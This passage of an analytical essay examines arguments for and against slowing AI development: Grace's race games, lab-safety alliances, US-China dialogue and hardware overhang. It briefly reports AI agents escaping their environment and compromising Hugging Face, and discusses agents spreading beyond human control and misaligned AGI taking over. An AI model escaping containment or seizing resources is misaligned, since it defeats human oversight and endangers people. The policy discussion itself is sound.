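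She then changed the rules to create two more games. In the "suicide race", if anyone builds, everything is destroyed and both players lose their 10 units. In the "safety-or-suicide race", building might destroy everything, but if the world survives, the players divide the spoils as in the arms race. Grace set the chance of doom at 50 per cent, so each payoff is halfway between those in the other two games. The table shows one player's expected payoffs, and the other player's are the mirror image.

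| | Arms race | Suicide race | 50 per cent chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |
| Only you build | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only your rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the arms race, building is the better choice regardless of what your rival does. It gets you −1 instead of −10 if they build, and 9 instead of 0 if they don't. In the suicide race, building is always the worse choice, so someone who thinks misaligned AI means near-certain death has no reason to race just because other people might build it. With a 50 per cent chance of doom, the best choice is to match your rival, so neither player gains by changing course alone when both are building or both are holding back. But both are better off if they hold back, since they get 0 each instead of −6.

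Grace said that her numbers were made up, and that a low enough chance of doom would turn the third game back into an arms race, while a high enough one would turn it into a suicide race. She didn't say where the boundaries lie, but we can calculate them from her payoffs. If the chance of doom is p and your rival builds, you can expect −1 − 10p from building and −10 from passing, so building is better if p is below 0.9. If your rival passes, you can expect 9 − 20p from building and 0 from passing, so building is better if p is below 0.45. Building is therefore always best when the chance of doom is below 45 per cent, copying your rival is best between 45 and 90 per cent, and passing is always best above 90 per cent.

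When the chance of doom is in the middle range, your best choice depends on how likely you think your rival is to build. If the chance of doom is 50 per cent and you think there is a 20 per cent chance that your rival will build, your expected payoff is −2 whether you build or pass. If you think your rival is more likely than that to build, building is the better choice. The threshold rises to 50 per cent when the chance of doom is 60 per cent, and to 80 per cent when it is 75 per cent.

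Two players who would both much prefer that nobody build AI may still both build it, because each moderately doubts that the other will hold back. At a 50 per cent chance of doom, holding back is the better choice only if you are at least 80 per cent sure that your rival will too. A bare promise may not make you that sure, but inspections might. It is harder to be that sure with more rivals. If each of five rivals has an independent 5 per cent chance of going ahead, there is about a 23 per cent chance that at least one will, which is enough to make building the better choice.

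### How far the games can be trusted

In Grace's payoffs, losing to a rival is exactly as bad as extinction, since you lose 10 units either way. This greatly strengthens the case for racing. If extinction instead meant losing 100 units and everything else stayed the same, building alone would be worthwhile only if the chance of doom were below about 8 per cent. In the surveys Grace cited, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction from AI at 5 to 10 per cent. With Grace's original payoffs, that estimate implies a plain arms race, but if extinction is ten times as bad as defeat, it is close to the point where starting a race stops making sense.

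But making extinction worse doesn't weaken the case for matching a rival who is already building. The boundary for that choice stays at 90 per cent, because the game assumes that the risk is the same whether one side builds or both do. That assumption is doubtful, since two sides in a hurry may each take less care. *The Hopium Wars*, an essay against the idea that democracies should scale up AI quickly to keep the upper hand, argues that if the West tries this, China will almost certainly do the same and both will cut corners on safety. Even a small increase in risk could change the answer. With extinction counted as a loss of 100 units and a 30 per cent chance of doom when only your rival builds, joining in is a mistake if it raises that chance above 36 per cent.

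One LessWrong commenter thought Grace's payoffs left out much of what attracts people to AI. The commenter had the impression that policymakers, and AI researchers in particular, were far more enthusiastic about the gains than her games reflected, and that governments were also more afraid of each other. In the games, building only moves property from one player to the other. If each player also gains 10 units whenever somebody builds and the world survives, being the only builder is worthwhile up to a 63 per cent chance of doom instead of 45.

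The most serious problem with the games is that both players agree about the danger, which real developers do not. Suppose one lab puts the chance of doom at 70 per cent and its rival puts it at 20 per cent. With Grace's original payoffs, the rival will build whatever the worried lab does. The worried lab knows this, and by its own estimate it can expect −8 from building and −10 from passing, so it builds too. This is very close to what Alexander described. With these payoffs, he is right about any lab facing an optimistic rival that will build regardless, unless the lab is more than 90 per cent sure of doom.

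The worried lab could change its mind if a rival's victory were less bad for it. If that victory meant a loss of 2 units instead of 10, the lab could expect −7.6 from passing, and it should pass. So the race objection depends heavily on how much worse the future would be if the other side won.

### Whose values would win?

Grace described arguing about this with friends. She would say that nobody has a reason to race if winning would kill both sides. They would answer that racing is worth it if there is a small chance of surviving and their own side would do a bit better with the result, because the whole future is at stake. She would suggest working on safety instead, since that helps whoever wins. They would reply that the other side might not use the research and probably had worse values.

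Grace doubted that foreign values were much worse in the long run, and thought any humans helped by a vast intelligence would have a similar chance of creating something wonderful. Her friends worried that a more foolish project would use AI to make a poorly considered version of its values permanent. Grace then made a spreadsheet to work through the question.

In its first model, two players divide their effort between safety and capabilities. The more a player puts into capabilities relative to the other, the more likely they are to build AGI first. Each player's safety is the sum of their own safety work and a fraction of the other's. The winner's AGI is either aligned or misaligned, and each case leads to a range of futures, from utopia to extinction. In a second model, the players choose how fast to go, and the amount of alignment work is fixed in advance.

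Grace then described a case where, in the first model, you should go as slowly as possible, even though it sounds as if you should race. In this case, unaligned AGI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in something mediocre. Your rival puts everything into capabilities. You have a 50 per cent chance of winning if you do the same, and no chance if you put everything into safety. You would make perfect use of an aligned AGI, while your rival has a 5 per cent chance of ending up with something mediocre and bad. Half of your safety work also makes your rival's AGI safer.

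In a rough calculation, safety matters more than winning the race. The calculation uses the values in Grace's example: 1 for utopia, 0 for extinction, and 0.05 or −0.05 for mediocre futures. It assumes that full safety effort guarantees alignment, that half as much gives an even chance of it, and that an unaligned AGI can still lead to utopia if it causes neither doom nor lock-in. Winning with an unaligned AGI is then worth about 0.86, while a rival's win with an aligned one is worth about 0.95.

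If you race, you win with an unaligned AGI half of the time, and your rival does the other half. If you put everything into safety, your rival always wins, but half of the time with an aligned AGI. The second plan differs only in replacing your unaligned victories with aligned victories for your rival, which are worth more.

Fairly modest changes would reverse this comparison. All-out racing would be better than all-out safety if your rival had more than about a 13 per cent chance of wasting an aligned AGI, instead of 5 per cent. Racing would also be better if your rival ignored your safety work, because you would be giving up your chance of winning for nothing, or if alignment were so hard that half of your effort achieved nothing in your rival's hands. A higher risk of doom would favour safety, since it makes winning with unaligned AI worth less. Grace deliberately chose a case where AI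 was fairly safe.

The most questionable assumption is that half of your safety work reaches your rival. A company that spends almost nothing on safety might not adopt other people's methods either, especially if they make its product slower or more expensive. But methods that also make a product more useful would spread easily. Grace thought her models "probably aren't very good" and used them only to show that it isn't obvious whether to go faster or slower. They do show this, but they don't establish that slowing down is right for any actual lab.

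Five months later, Grace (2023) put the argument to a wider public in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, an article for Time magazine. She wrote that the kind of game AI developers are in depends on several things, including how much safety they gain by going slower, whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster, and how others respond. She also compared developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might run, and that they could run more carefully than Bob.

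The comparison fits a careful lab that races because it fears a careless one. But it depends on everyone in the crowd knowing that the ice is thin. If Bob thinks he is on solid ground, he will run no matter what the others do.

Grace also pointed out in the Time article that a developer's payoffs can differ from everyone else's. Most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but investors and researchers who hope for money and fame might care a lot. A lab can therefore be in a real race even when the public would be better off if no lab raced. This makes the race objection more believable as a prediction about labs, but less persuasive as a reason for the public to let them hurry.

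### Racing and having a reason to race

In 2026 Grace was still trying to explain this distinction. People would tell her that the developers plainly were racing, and said so themselves. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) answers by comparing them to chess champions who play chess as hard as they can at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are certainly playing chess, but the event isn't a chess tournament, and any of them who want to win a prize are making a mistake by playing it.

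Her new comparison was with cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can get one. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and you can't find out by watching how hard other cities pull.

Grace cared whether racing is really in each side's interest because people use the race to justify going fast despite serious harm to others, and to justify giving up on persuading rivals to slow down. Both justifications fail if racing isn't in each side's interest. If rivals are only mistaken about their interests, better information might stop them.

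That is true but incomplete, because a mistaken rival is still dangerous. A lab has to respond to what its rival will do, and the rival may act on a false belief for years. According to *A Race to Extinction* in Harvard International Review, many politicians and defence planners in the United States and China believe that the winner of the AI race will secure global dominance. If so, each side will act on that belief and take the other's behaviour as confirmation.

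One LessWrong commenter found it very odd that Grace discussed arms races through imaginary payoffs and left out the obvious historical case, nuclear research during the Second World War. As the commenter remembered it, American nuclear researchers thought there was a real chance their work would cause human extinction, for instance because a test explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they built the bomb anyway. Grace's third game predicts this choice for people who think doom is unlikely and defeat would be terrible. The precedent suggests that fear of extinction may not be enough to stop a race in wartime, though AI developers in 2022 were not working under wartime conditions.

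### What is a lead worth?

The race objection depends on the assumption that a careful winner could make AGI safe. Grace thought it was futile for safety-minded developers to win the race if they could not make it safe enough for anyone to survive, and she considered this a serious possibility. Racing could also leave them less time to work out how to make it safe.

*Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the danger of superhuman AI, takes a harder line. It answers "No" to the question of whether the good guys should hurry to keep the lead. It argues that current methods don't produce AIs that do what their operators intend, and that solving this would normally take a lot of trial and error, for which there is no room. It adds that the operators at Chernobyl neglected careful safety manuals for a reactor that scientists understood well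 in theory, while AI engineers lack the scientific understanding they would need to succeed at alignment.

If that is right, it makes almost no difference who wins. Many people in AI safety are less pessimistic. They think that a careful lab with enough time could do much better than a careless one. In that case a lead is valuable, because a lab that is a year ahead can stop for some months to study its system and still be first. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure that the next generation of AI won't destroy humanity. Even if AI systems do most of the alignment work, how long they have still matters.

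A lead helps only if the lab is willing to use it to slow down, though, and a lab that got ahead by racing may find that hard. One forum commenter argued that a careful lab has to compromise on safety along the way, because it needs investors and talented staff and can't attract them if it says too loudly that AI should slow down. By the same reasoning, such a lab works against slowdown policies and adds to the impression that there is a race.

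Scott Alexander, who had originally raised the race objection, later pointed out a tension in it. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on Astral Codex Ten, he argues against people who say both that AI is just another technology, so nobody needs to worry about alignment, and that worrying about alignment would cause an unacceptable delay in a race that has to be won. If AI is like electricity or cars, a country that falls behind can copy the technology and catch up. Coming second is a disaster only if AI is far more powerful than that, and then alignment matters enormously.

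This is a strong reply to someone who dismisses the danger, but it doesn't address Alexander's original worry that people who take alignment seriously would lose to people who don't.

How much a leading country can slow down without losing its lead depends on how far ahead it is and how its rival makes progress. Notes accompanying a copy of *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describe a Chinese "fast follow" strategy and a ten-year plan to catch up in chip production. If the leader slows down, a country that mostly follows will slow down too, because it has less to copy, but it will also catch up and may then go ahead on its own. A slowdown by the leader alone could therefore slow the whole field for a time, but it would shrink the leader's advantage.

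Access to chips affects how long China would take to catch up. A commenter on the LessWrong post *China won't win the AI race* called US controls on chip sales to China the main constraint on the country, and found it weird that the US government had been relaxing them. Anyone who opposes a slowdown because China might catch up has reason to object to this too, since selling China more chips shortens the American lead without giving anyone more time for safety work.

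The same commenter thought China had a better chance than the post allowed, because the biggest strategic gains might come from automating industry. Winning that way would be less decisive and less permanent than if a superintelligence, or whoever controls it, quickly took over the world. A temporary slowdown would then also be less risky for the leading country, because falling behind for a year or two wouldn't permanently decide the future.

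### Getting out of the race

Grace thought the usual way out of an arms race was to look for things the model leaves out, such as the players' ability to talk. In many versions of her games, doing nothing is stable for both sides as long as each knows that the other understands this. She warned that holding back on your own doesn't necessarily make sense when you know your rival is mistaken and racing anyway, but she thought it a good strategy in theory if you also communicate.

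Grace's alternatives to a world treaty, such as accurate information, stigma and similar local laws, would each lower the chance that the other side builds, which is what matters in the middle range of her third game. She thought governments might pass such laws separately because any rational government should fear losing power to automated systems that seek power and whose goals nobody can verify. None of the alternatives would reliably stop a determined dissenter, except for laws within the countries that passed them.

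Grace also argued that when people said "we" would lose the race, they usually meant the United States or the AI safety community, as though nobody else could act. If the United States would be willing to restrain AI but can't because China would barge ahead, she reasoned, then China is in an excellent position to reduce the risk, since it could propose that both slow down and the United States would agree. Grace thought it might be possible to explain this to the relevant people in China. She had recently written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia, of whom perhaps a hundred replied, and it had felt much like dealing with researchers in the United States.

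Her logical point is sound, although answering an email is a long way from changing a national policy. An American who says "we would slow down if they did" has described a deal, and should want to find out whether the other side would take it. Each side would also need to check that the other was keeping to the deal, which is difficult with AI. Nuclear inspectors can look for large quantities of radioactive material. A reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that AGI is much easier to work on in secret than nuclear technology, even at well-known companies, because an inspector who looks round the offices or reads the code won't necessarily understand what is going on. Another reader wondered how anyone could write a rule that bans AGI but permits safe kinds of machine learning, when nobody knows how to make an AGI.

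Large stocks of specialised chips are the closest equivalent for AI, and governments can try to track them, but companies may still find ways round the rules. A LessWrong commenter on Grace's essay noted that after the United States restricted exports of computing power to China, the chip maker Nvidia reportedly produced a version of its A100 chip, the A800, that kept to the letter of the rules but probably not the spirit. The commenter was watching this closely as a test of whether governments can control compute.

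At a White House meeting in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to begin a formal dialogue on AI between their governments. The Americans call it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, described the dialogue's subject as the technology's risks and benefits.

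The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports further details that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave on 10 November. Trump and Xi were to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, where a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders would open on 18 November. Bessent expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences and would go on competing.

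These talks are evidence against the claim that China is too hard to talk to about AI risk, but much weaker evidence that either country would slow down. Nothing Bessent described limits what anyone may build, and The Straits Times reported that in September Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Grace's proposal assumed an American government that wanted to restrain AI and held back only for fear of China, which didn't seem to describe Trump's government.

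The dialogue could still make a later deal easier. If the two countries learn to test models in similar ways, they will more easily agree on which systems are dangerous, and a history of honest incident reports would give each some reason to trust the other. But an alert channel depends on each government choosing to report its own accidents. It wouldn't let Washington or Beijing check that the other had stopped a training run. In the middle range of Grace's third game, a player who can't check whether the other has stopped will often do better by building.

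## Would asking for a slowdown turn AI companies against safety researchers?

Many AI safety researchers in late 2022 worked at AI labs, had friends there, or hoped that the labs would one day use their methods. They worried that if they publicly called for slower progress, they would lose those jobs and friends, and the labs would not use their methods. Grace took this objection, like the one about races, from Scott Alexander. In her summary, agitating for slower AI would mean "defecting" against friends in capabilities research.

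Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher whom Grace quoted, thought that trying to slow AGI research through regulation would fail, because politicians, voters and businesses all like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also thought it would be "massively counterproductive", because AI researchers would come to see safety people as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Yudkowsky worried that spreading fear about AI would alienate the top labs.

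Byrnes's version is the bleakest because he expects a campaign for regulation to alienate researchers and achieve nothing. If regulation worked, it might be worth losing some friendships. His reason for expecting failure is the weaker part of his argument, since governments have restricted nuclear power and medical trials despite the jobs and cures at stake. Without it, he still has a prediction about how researchers would feel, but one would have to weigh that against whatever the campaign achieved.

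### The alliance with the labs

Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, the essay Grace was answering, describes "a sort of alliance" between the companies and the alignment community. Alexander traced it to the founding of the labs, which people who feared AI had helped start and fund. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. His co-founder Demis Hassabis had talked of pausing as superintelligence got close, so that the world's best mathematicians could study the system in detail. The press introduced OpenAI as Elon Musk's attempt to make sure AI didn't destroy the world. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers then left to found Anthropic, which raised $580 million, most of it from effective altruists and from rationalists, members of the movement that grew up around LessWrong.

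Alexander thought the safety side could lose several benefits if it ran a hostile campaign. Labs employed alignment researchers, funded them well and gave them access to the latest models, and he insisted that these teams did good work and weren't just for show. Future safety researchers would have to come largely from students, academics and open-source programmers, who liked AI research and felt neutral or positive about safety. If the community tried as hard as it could to stop AI research, these groups might come to see the community the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

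Friendly labs might also agree to temporary measures. Alexander knew of one team that was trying to get everyone to adopt a common policy on publishing potentially dangerous results, and the companies were listening. Hassabis sometimes said he might slow DeepMind down as it got close to superintelligence, and other labs might join him.

The last benefit was a lab's willingness to use safety methods at the critical moment. Alexander asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to reach it in 2044. He expected OpenAI to try whatever half-baked alignment measures were available, even if they took extra time and money, whereas Mark Zuckerberg had called warnings about existential risk "irresponsible". But Alexander had made up the dates, and he acknowledged that if the gap were thirty years, alignment might advance so much that even sceptics would pay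 attention.

He found the argument for turning on the companies "pretty slim", because doing so would hurt the closest ones, barely affect the others, and give up all these advantages.

Some of the benefits he listed are more fragile than others. A lab has commercial reasons to employ people who can make its models do what users ask, so it would probably keep some kind of alignment team even if it was annoyed. It could much more easily withdraw early access from outside researchers or ignore a proposal about publication. Students' goodwill depends on what the campaign asks for, since a student who wants to build medical software has little reason to resent a limit on the very largest models.

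Alexander also didn't think friendship with the labs ruled out slowing them down. He considered a rule that would let only three big companies research AGI and require them to do it slowly and carefully. This would satisfy the alignment community and delight the three companies, much as large drug makers benefit from regulations that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow. He hated the idea as "a sort-of-libertarian" but was willing to accept it. The rule would be a fairly drastic slowdown, and safety researchers could hardly help draft it if the companies weren't speaking to them. So his argument is a much stronger objection to shaming labs than to slowing them down.

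Readers often missed that Alexander had meant his essay as an overview of different opinions. Grace criticised it in an interview in late summer 2022, months before her own post. That September, in a note that an archive of his blog lists under *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, Alexander doubted that she really disagreed with him, since he had been describing a range of views. By March 2023 people were citing him as an authority against slowing AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 268* he asked them to stop and wrote, "I'm not against it." He said he had written the essay because every few weeks somebody would call for slower AI without giving any specifics, everyone would agree, and nothing would happen. Now people were writing the same essays and blaming him for the lack of action.

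### How far apart are the two sides?

Alexander's comparison with oil companies assumes that safety and capabilities researchers are natural opponents who happen to get along. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply with the same title, argues that they get along because they want nearly the same thing. Both groups tend to believe that humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AGI is the best tool for building it. They disagree mainly about how hard AGI will be to align.

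Most environmentalists don't share the oil companies' aims in this way. Some want society to use less energy, and others want plenty of energy from sources other than fossil fuels. A third group accepts that fossil fuels will remain important and tries to make them cleaner, for instance by removing sulphur from coal smoke or building pipelines that leak less. AI Impacts thought AI safety researchers were like this last group. Nobody would be surprised if a pipeline safety specialist founded a fracking company, and by the same logic it isn't surprising that safety researchers join or start AI labs.

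If this is right, asking for a slowdown should be less offensive than Alexander feared. Someone who wants the same future as a capabilities researcher, but later and more safely, isn't attacking that researcher's way of life. But the shared hope may also have made safety researchers slow to consider whether humanity needs AGI at all. AI Impacts wanted more people to care about long-term progress without accepting that AGI is inevitable, as environmentalists do when they look for other sources of energy. People could try to cure diseases or colonise space directly, instead of building an AGI to do it. A campaign for that approach would threaten the labs' central project, and their staff would have more reason to see it as hostile.

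### Grace's replies

Grace first answered that most AI researchers presumably don't want to destroy the world and that many agree the risk is serious, so pushing for caution is a way of cooperating with them. She cited a survey in which researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 to 10 per cent, and noted that about half of them were more pessimistic than she was.

The survey shows that fear of extinction extended beyond LessWrong. It doesn't show that researchers wanted to be slowed down, because a person can believe in a 5 per cent risk and still think the benefits are worth it. It also counts every respondent equally, while a few executives and senior researchers decide how fast a lab goes. The LessWrong commenter who thought the most powerful people at labs wanted to race gave some possible reasons. A researcher who thinks an AI takeover is unlikely, and whose lab seems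 more responsible than most, can make a fairly credible case for getting ahead. They might point to the lab's non-profit board or the share of its staff who work on alignment. They might also fear a permanent Chinese dictatorship more than an AI takeover.

Grace's second reply objected to the word "defecting", which in game theory means breaking off cooperation for private gain and in ordinary speech suggests disloyalty. She thought that AI researchers have no moral right to endanger the world, so people who ask them to be careful aren't taking anything from them. She also found it odd to call it cooperation when one side builds dangerous AI and the other is afraid to say what it wants. If labs would respond badly, she thought people should say "we might get punished" instead of "we shouldn't defect". She argued that moral condemnation should fall, if on anything, on building machines that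 will plausibly destroy the world, or on standing by while somebody does.

She also thought the accusation could be self-fulfilling. If you always call seeing your friends "cheating on my partner", your partner may reasonably start to feel hurt by something innocent. Similarly, safety people who describe a call for caution as a betrayal teach capabilities researchers to see it as one.

I think Grace is right about the word, with one exception. Alexander asked whether the community should keep the alliance or turn on the companies "when they least expect". Someone who accepted a lab's money and private access as an ally while secretly preparing a campaign against it would be betraying its trust in the ordinary sense. Asking openly for a slower pace breaks no promise that Alexander describes.

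Replacing "defect" with "get punished" doesn't remove the practical worry, though, because a lab that cuts off access does the same damage whether or not it is being unfair. The wording still matters because people can estimate the harm from a punishment and may decide to accept it, whereas discussion tends to end when people invoke a duty not to betray their friends.

Grace allowed that things would be more complicated if the researchers were confident they wouldn't destroy the world and she merely disagreed with them. She asked how confident any responsible person could be when the field's median estimate of that risk is so high. This is a good reason for confident researchers to be humble, but they may not accept it, and will then see the campaign as an obstacle put up by people who are wrong.

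#### Who is "we"?

Grace's complaint about the word "we" applies to relations with labs as well as to races. She replied that even if a slowdown campaign were a betrayal, only the AI safety community could commit it. Many other people have a stake in whether AI kills everyone, and some of them could push for a slowdown. She called it a "huge oversight" to give up on slowing AI because one group was badly placed to try.

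This suggests a division of labour in which insiders stay on good terms with the labs and outsiders campaign. It works only if capabilities researchers can tell the two groups apart and don't hold one responsible for the other. Alexander came to doubt that they could. In 2026 he argued on X with Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. Alexander thought Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, sometimes wrote strangely about AI risk because he wanted to show both that it was serious and that he wasn't "one of those MIRI people". Alexander also said he often met readers who had taken the risk seriously only after reading somebody less off-putting than MIRI.

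Another participant thought this blamed MIRI far too much, and said Amodei's main difficulty was that most people find a catastrophe within a few years implausible, and that his core audience had never heard of MIRI. Both accounts could be true, but of different readers. Capabilities researchers in the San Francisco area would be much more likely than the general public to be able to tell the safety groups apart, and more likely to have a grudge against one of them.

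#### A careful person in the room

Safety researchers often argued for good relations with labs so that a careful person would be present when a lab made a dangerous decision. Grace replied that this matters little if the lab turns the AI on anyway. Whether she is right depends on how often careful insiders change what a lab does, and participants in the later arguments disagreed sharply about that.

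In his exchange with Bensinger, Alexander argued for having safety-minded people inside AI labs. If MIRI had got its way, he claimed, Anthropic would never have existed and no safety-minded people would have joined labs. The race would now be between xAI, Meta and OpenAI, and their only alignment teams would be those that stop models saying bad words. The world would have gained a couple of years, which he considered pointless. He thought the important thing was how alert people are by the time AI becomes dangerous, and that a delay would postpone the alertness as much as the danger.

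That last step is doubtful. People become more alert partly by watching AI improve, but they also learn from argument and research, which would continue during a delay. His account of the missing alignment teams is harder to dismiss, though nobody can check it.

Bensinger had started the argument by complaining that effective altruists had been a major early source of money and talent for two leading AI companies. In his follow-up, he said the movement's effect on AI risk was probably beneficial, though he was highly uncertain, and that he wasn't trying to scapegoat it. He had aimed his criticism at Anthropic and at the movement's entanglements, especially those of its large funder Open Philanthropy.

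In a 2023 forum exchange with Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, a commenter guessed that over about nine months Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months, mostly because competition had led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. Karnofsky replied that releasing a product some months early doesn't bring forward the most powerful AI by the same amount, since research would have continued in the meantime. He had worried about this kind of acceleration in mid-2022, but thought a careful lab like Anthropic added much less of it once ChatGPT was out.

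The commenter's figure is only a guess. But if careful labs speed up the field at all, keeping the alliance has a downside too.

### Would smaller requests work better?

The commenter who doubted that powerful lab staff wanted to slow down recommended asking for less, such as safety testing. The commenter thought labs were reasonable to worry about holding back alone, because it might leave them less able to do helpful things. Industry-wide rules would need broad support that didn't yet exist. The commenter thought better evidence could help build that support, but pretending it already existed would lead people to try the wrong things.

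This is sensible advice about what a lab is likely to grant in a given year. It is less useful for judging whether a bigger request does any harm, since a lab can refuse to stop training and still agree to safety tests. Some small requests would also turn into slowdowns in Grace's broad sense. For example, a lab that promises not to release a model until it passes certain tests has to delay the release if the model fails.

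Anthropic's critic in the exchange with Karnofsky thought labs had used modest measures to avoid stronger ones. Labs wanted everybody to wait until tests showed that a model was dangerous before deciding what to do, whereas most industries must first show that a product is safe. The labs mostly described slowing down as something for the distant future, though many of their staff expected extremely capable AI within five years. The critic wanted activists to copy Henry Spira, an animal rights campaigner, and put public pressure on AI companies until those companies had some idea how to align their systems.

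Karnofsky thought an adversarial social movement could do good, mostly by getting people to take the risks more seriously and so creating the political will for safety standards and monitoring. It might also buy time. He thought it far from obvious that an AI company had to oppose regulation, since major companies in other industries had often supported rules that slowed everyone down. On this view, outside pressure makes smaller requests easier to win, because a lab facing demands to stop has more reason to offer testing. Byrnes had expected the same pressure to make researchers more stubborn.

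Pressure can also affect the people who apply it. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo asked whether hacker culture could have developed among people who were boycotting computers. He wanted pause advocates to consider how to have a good effect on their community's culture and thinking, since this might not happen by default, but he wasn't telling them to stop.

### The cost of keeping quiet

Fear of alienating labs influenced what safety researchers were willing to hear from each other. *What just happened?*, a history of how alignment research came to boost capabilities at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, describes how its writer went back to a critical post from that period and found their own strong downvote on it. The writer thought they had cast it because they were scared of the alignment community alienating OpenAI. Years later they were "viscerally horrified" by how sycophantic they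 had been. They could recall very few other discussions of the subject before ChatGPT.

This is one person's memory of one vote, but it shows how the alienation objection could suppress criticism without any lab threatening anybody. *An open letter to EA and AI safety on decelerating AI* describes similar pressure on people who wanted to slow AI down. Its writer had friends in AI safety who were at least somewhat sympathetic to the idea, but heard surprisingly little open discussion of it and thought the community implicitly branded those who spoke up as "fringe" or "radical". If so, the community was discouraging its own members from speaking up while worrying about how labs would treat it.

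The alliance also depended on safety people judging their allies well. Grace's essay appeared weeks after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a prominent effective altruist. One LessWrong commenter concluded from this and other events that effective altruists and rationalists might be poor judges of character and probably trusted one another too readily. Another already saw OpenAI, like FTX, as a case where the community had overestimated someone's integrity. A former climate activist, who had once organised a protest outside Exxon's offices, complained in *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* that the front-runners in the race people feared were all AI safety companies. The activist said ChatGPT had drawn billions into capabilities research from people who would never otherwise have looked at AI.

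### What the labs did next

By 2026 some of the people safety researchers had feared offending were themselves calling for a slower pace. In July AI company employees published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Axios published *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) between the two. By then OpenAI had paused parts of its work on its most advanced models, after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned in a personal essay about AI agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. He wrote that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act."

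Byrnes's prediction seems unlikely to always be true of AI researchers, because a lab whose own executive warns of losing control of AI can't easily dismiss everyone who wants more caution as a Luddite.

It doesn't follow that a campaign in 2022 would have been harmless. By the time Ball wrote, the labs' staff had watched AI agents break into another company, and people can welcome a warning after an accident that they would have resented before it. The harms Alexander feared would also be hard to see afterwards, because nobody keeps a record of the students who decided against safety research or the models that a lab chose not to share. And a lab that wants someone to slow the whole race is asking for its rivals to slow down too, whereas Alexander worried about a campaign that would mostly restrain the labs that listened.

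The change also doesn't show that years of friendly relations worked, because two explanations fit what happened. Alexander credits safety-minded people at the labs for the fact that the head of a leading lab was pleading with policymakers to wake up. But the labs might equally have changed their minds because their systems had become frightening, in which case earlier pressure might have brought the change sooner.

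Labs have also fought particular laws while agreeing that AI is dangerous. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of Grace's essay had asked how hard AI companies would lobby against a slowdown, and would have put much less effort into ordinary AI policy if the companies behaved like the fossil fuel industry. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and the governor vetoed it. Good relations with safety researchers didn't stop OpenAI from opposing the bill. A lab's business interests seem to predict its response to a specific rule better than its staff's feelings about the people who proposed it.

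In September 2026 the labs also faced an American government that had largely resisted binding AI rules and saw slowing down as a threat in itself. Axios quoted a Treasury official as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

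## Would slowing AI now cause a faster and more dangerous jump later?

Some people thought a slowdown was possible but opposed it because they expected AI progress to jump afterward, making up much of the delay. They called this problem an overhang. In a hardware overhang, more compute is available than current AI systems use, and labs could quickly use the rest once a restriction ends or a better method appears.

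Suppose a government limits the size of training runs, while chip makers keep selling better chips and researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. A lab that gets around the limit, or waits for it to end, can then train a far more capable system than anyone has seen, without spending years on the sizes in between. Jeffrey Heninger imagined a five-year worldwide ban of this kind in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023). He pointed out that afterwards safety researchers would have less time to work with the most advanced models, and society would have less time to adapt to each level of capability before the next one arrived.

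Rohin Shah doubted that anyone should slow AI down, mainly because he worried about overhangs and about penalising careful developers. He counted better algorithms as well as more compute as part of an overhang, and thought that both would make it easier for a future misaligned AI to take over. He compared this to the saying that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months.

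Shah's version of the argument applies even if a slowdown ends gradually. If a slowdown worked perfectly and postponed AGI by five years, the first AGI would still arrive in a world with five more years' worth of chips and algorithms. Running a trained model takes much less compute than training it, so a misaligned AGI could make many copies of itself, and after the delay it would have more hardware to run them on. One has to weigh this drawback of waiting against whatever alignment researchers achieve in the same five years.

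Grace knew of arguments like these and listed three reasons why it might be safer for AI to go fast at present:

- If people build what they can as soon as they can, progress should be smoother. It would be harder for one group to shoot ahead and seize power, and people would be less likely to trust a system that turns out to be much more powerful than they expected.
- If there is only so much slowing down to be done, for instance because a lab has a limited lead, and safety research works better with more advanced AI, it might be better to save the slowdown for later.
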